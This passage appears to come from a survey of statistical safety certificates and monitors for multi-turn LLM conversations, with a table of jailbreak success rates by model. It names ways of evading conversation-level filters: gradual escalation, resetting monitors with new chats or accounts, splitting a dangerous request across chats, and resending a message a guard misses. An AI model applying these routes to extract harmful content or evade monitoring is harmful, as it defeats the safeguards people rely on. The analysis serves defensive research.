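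*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* seeks a safety guarantee that falls more slowly over a conversation than the one obtained by multiplying per-turn probabilities. If each turn has a 95% chance of staying safe, multiplication guarantees only a 60% chance over 10 turns and 8% over 50. The paper proves that no better guarantee is possible in general, using a system in which each turn is independent of the others. It then adds two assumptions about conversations.

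The first is persistence. From any safe state, with probability at least β, the next state is also safe and keeps a set share of its margin. The paper says this improves the guarantee whenever β is higher than the worst-case chance of staying safe for one turn. But β can't be higher. A turn that stays safe and keeps its margin is also a turn that stays safe, so the probability of the former can't exceed that of the latter. (For Llama-2, the paper's estimates are 0.79 and 0.78, a difference that must come from the estimation.)

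The other assumption is that conversations fall into clusters of similar content, and that the model is safer while the user stays in one cluster than when the user moves to another. In the paper's example of 20 turns with three moves, this assumption raises the guarantee from 12% to 24%. But the user decides when to move, and with a move at every turn, the same formula gives less than 0.1%.

The paper tested six models, all now old. For GPT-4o, it certified a 55% chance of staying safe over five turns and 32% over ten. Under attacks that escalated gradually, the model stayed safe in 78% of trials over five turns and 62% over ten. These results are reassuring, but the certificate doesn't guarantee them, because it covers only messages within five character edits of a reference message, which allows for typing errors but not a new argument.

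A barrier function can also act on a probability. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that a system stays safe over a set number of coming steps and limits how fast this chance may fall. If the required level is 95%, the current chance is 99% and the strictness is 0.5, one step may lower the chance to 97% on average. The paper proves that the expected value of this chance then stays above 95%, and demonstrates the method on a simulated car on a slippery road.

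Their rule also has to hold after a failure, when it requires the controller to raise the chance of safety again. A controller can do this for a car that has left its lane, but not for a user who has already read dangerous instructions. The method also needs a model of how the system changes over time, with only some quantities unknown, such as the friction of the road, and nobody has such a model for conversations.

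### What a new chat erases

An operator could use such limits to cap the length of conversations. In the persistence paper's example, with β at 0.98 and a tolerated risk of 10%, the cap is five turns. But the user can get around the cap by opening a new chat, which would also reset the monitor of Mishra and colleagues, since it adds up risk over a single session.

Each new chat is another attempt, so risk adds up over chats as it does over turns. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) found that tests that check only a model's most probable reply understate this risk. Among the models with stronger safety training, most of the risk came from prompts whose most probable reply was safe.

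*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts how many replies a model can generate for a given prompt before the first unsafe one. The method gives a lower limit on this number that should hold for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. It allows replies to depend on one another, as they do when an attacker revises a prompt after each failure, so it is a reasonable basis for limiting retries.

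The prompts themselves, however, must be drawn independently from the same source as the calibration prompts, so the guarantee does not cover someone who searches for prompts on which the prediction is wrong. The formal guarantee is also weaker than the target. With 10,000 calibration prompts, a maximum weight of 10 per prompt and 95% confidence, the published bound guarantees only about 65% when the target is 90%.

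Instead of retrying the same request, a user can split it across several chats. Suppose a dangerous plan needs five facts, each harmless alone, and the user asks for each in a separate chat. Every conversation stays in its safe set and the filter's guarantee holds in all five, but the user still gets the plan. In this case, the transcript of a single chat is no longer an adequate state.

The natural response is to keep one state per account, so the filter treats all of a user's chats as one long conversation. This also lengthens the horizon, since someone who exchanges 20 messages a day with a chatbot reaches 1,000 turns in 50 days.

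The filter considerably reduces privacy because the operator has to keep a record of what people asked about their health, their fears or their families for as long as the pieces could still be combined. Letting users delete their history would let them reset the filter, but preventing deletion takes away their control over some of the most personal text they write. Storing a short safety note instead of the transcripts exposes less, though the note may omit a detail that matters later.

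Tracking state by account also causes errors that tracking a single chat would not. A nurse and her teenage son who share an account look like one person with an odd mixture of questions. A determined user can open a second account or go to another company's chatbot, and then no single operator sees the whole request. Anyone offering a guarantee should therefore specify whether it covers a conversation, an account or a person.

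### Attackers who learn and models that change

In principle, the game already covers attackers who adapt, because it is defined against the worst user within the range. But the monitor is a learned approximation, and attackers will look for its mistakes.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) bounds a monitor's error rate by running a guard on attacks it hasn't seen and counting the misses. If the guard catches all of 300 randomly drawn attacks, its miss rate for attacks of that kind is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. A guard with such a bound is a statistical substitute for the theorem's correct monitor. But an attacker who finds one message that the guard misses can send it again, and the guard's miss rate for that attacker may be close to 100%.

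*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes tests that remain statistically valid when the auditor chooses each case based on earlier results and stops at any time. The results describe the system only during the audit. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite assessment can guarantee a system's behaviour after the assessment ends if an adversary can wait until then to act, although continued monitoring can limit the damage.

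Even without an attacker, a model update can break the theorem's condition about correct predictions. Operators can retrain the filter or keep adjusting it while it is in use.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) applies the second approach to a different problem, predicting the largest number of steps an AI agent will need to complete a task. It builds on a rule that raises the prediction after a miss and lowers it slightly after a success. With a target of one miss in ten, each increase is nine times as large as each decrease, so the miss rate settles near 10%. The paper's version of the rule also works when someone stops a task early and nobody knows whether the prediction would have been right.

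This works even as users and agents change, but the guarantee is an average over time. A system with 100 misses in 1,000 tasks meets the target even if all 100 happen in the week after an update. That would be a poor way to prevent harm, since the filter would adjust to a new model's failures only after they happened. It would also depend on reports of those failures, and many users never report that a chatbot's advice hurt them.

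### Certificates from random conversations

Bajcsy and Fisac expect that learned systems will allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Lumos*. Methods that prove properties of a neural network from its weights don't scale to large language models, and outsiders have no access to the weights of most leading ones. There is also almost always some input that makes the model fail, so a claim that none exists would be false. They instead define a distribution of prompts, sample from it at random and bound the probability of failure. *Lumos* is a programming language for writing such distributions, which at least makes the assumed distribution explicit.

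The most direct application to conversations comes from Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*. They took 68 harmful goals concerning cybercrime or chemical and biological weapons. For each goal they prepared 100 related but less harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings. They then drew conversations in four ways:

- questions in random order, some with a known attack text in front
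- a path from one related question to the next
- a path that ends close to the harmful goal
- a path that tends to approach the goal after an answer and back away after a refusal

For every goal and method, GPT-4o judged whether any reply in each of 50 sampled conversations revealed the harmful information. The table gives the median limits of the 95% confidence intervals for the 40 cybercrime goals, as percentages of conversations. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

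| Model | Random order | Related path | Path ending near the goal | Path adapting to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7 | 0–11 | 0–11 | 0–7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21 | 12–37 | 20–47 | 20–47 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31 | 23–51 | 31–60 | 32–61 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37–66 | 26–55 | 43–72 | 39–68 |
| Mistral-Large | 65–89 | 40–69 | 53–81 | 57–83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94 | 47–75 | 54–81 | 54–81 |

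Claude Sonnet 4 did best when the questions came in random order, while DeepSeek-R1 did worst. A model's risk of failing in conversation therefore depends on the distribution of question sequences. None of the distributions tested describes ordinary users, and all of them are limited to a prepared set of questions.

The intervals are wide because 50 conversations is a small sample. Even if none of the 50 fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 7%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 conversations without a failure for each combination of goal and method. The medians in the table aren't guarantees for cybercrime as a whole, because each interval applies to only one goal.

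In 95 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and method, the lower limit on Claude Sonnet 4's failure rate in conversation was more than five percentage points above its failure rate on the same questions asked on their own. Wang and colleagues conclude that single-turn tests substantially underestimate the risk. Part of the gap must come from the extra attempts that a conversation allows.

Lower limits on the rate of harmful replies are more useful than upper limits. If more than half of randomly drawn conversations end in a harmful reply, someone who chooses questions deliberately should have little trouble getting one. A low upper limit is much less reassuring because it only limits the average over conversations. Even if only 2% of the conversations in a distribution end in a harmful reply, an attacker who knows which ones do can get one nearly every time.

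### Checking the certificate in use

A proof about a learned barrier function shows that a conversation stays safe if it evolves as the learned model predicts. The proof does not show that real conversations follow those predictions, which can be checked only on the deployed system.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests such a certificate while the system runs. The test raises an alarm if its running total reaches 100. If the certificate is valid, Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of this ever happening is at most 1%. An operator could run such a test after every model update to check whether the old filter still fits the updated model.

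The 1% limit depends on knowing how the system behaves when nothing is wrong. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a related test that compares how probable a monitor's scores are in successful and unsuccessful runs. The limit on false alarms is exact if those probabilities are known exactly, but it holds only with high probability if the threshold comes from a sample of past runs, because an unlucky sample can give the wrong threshold.

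Both limits concern false alarms. They don't bound how many invalid certificates the test will miss, or how many conversations will go wrong before it detects one.
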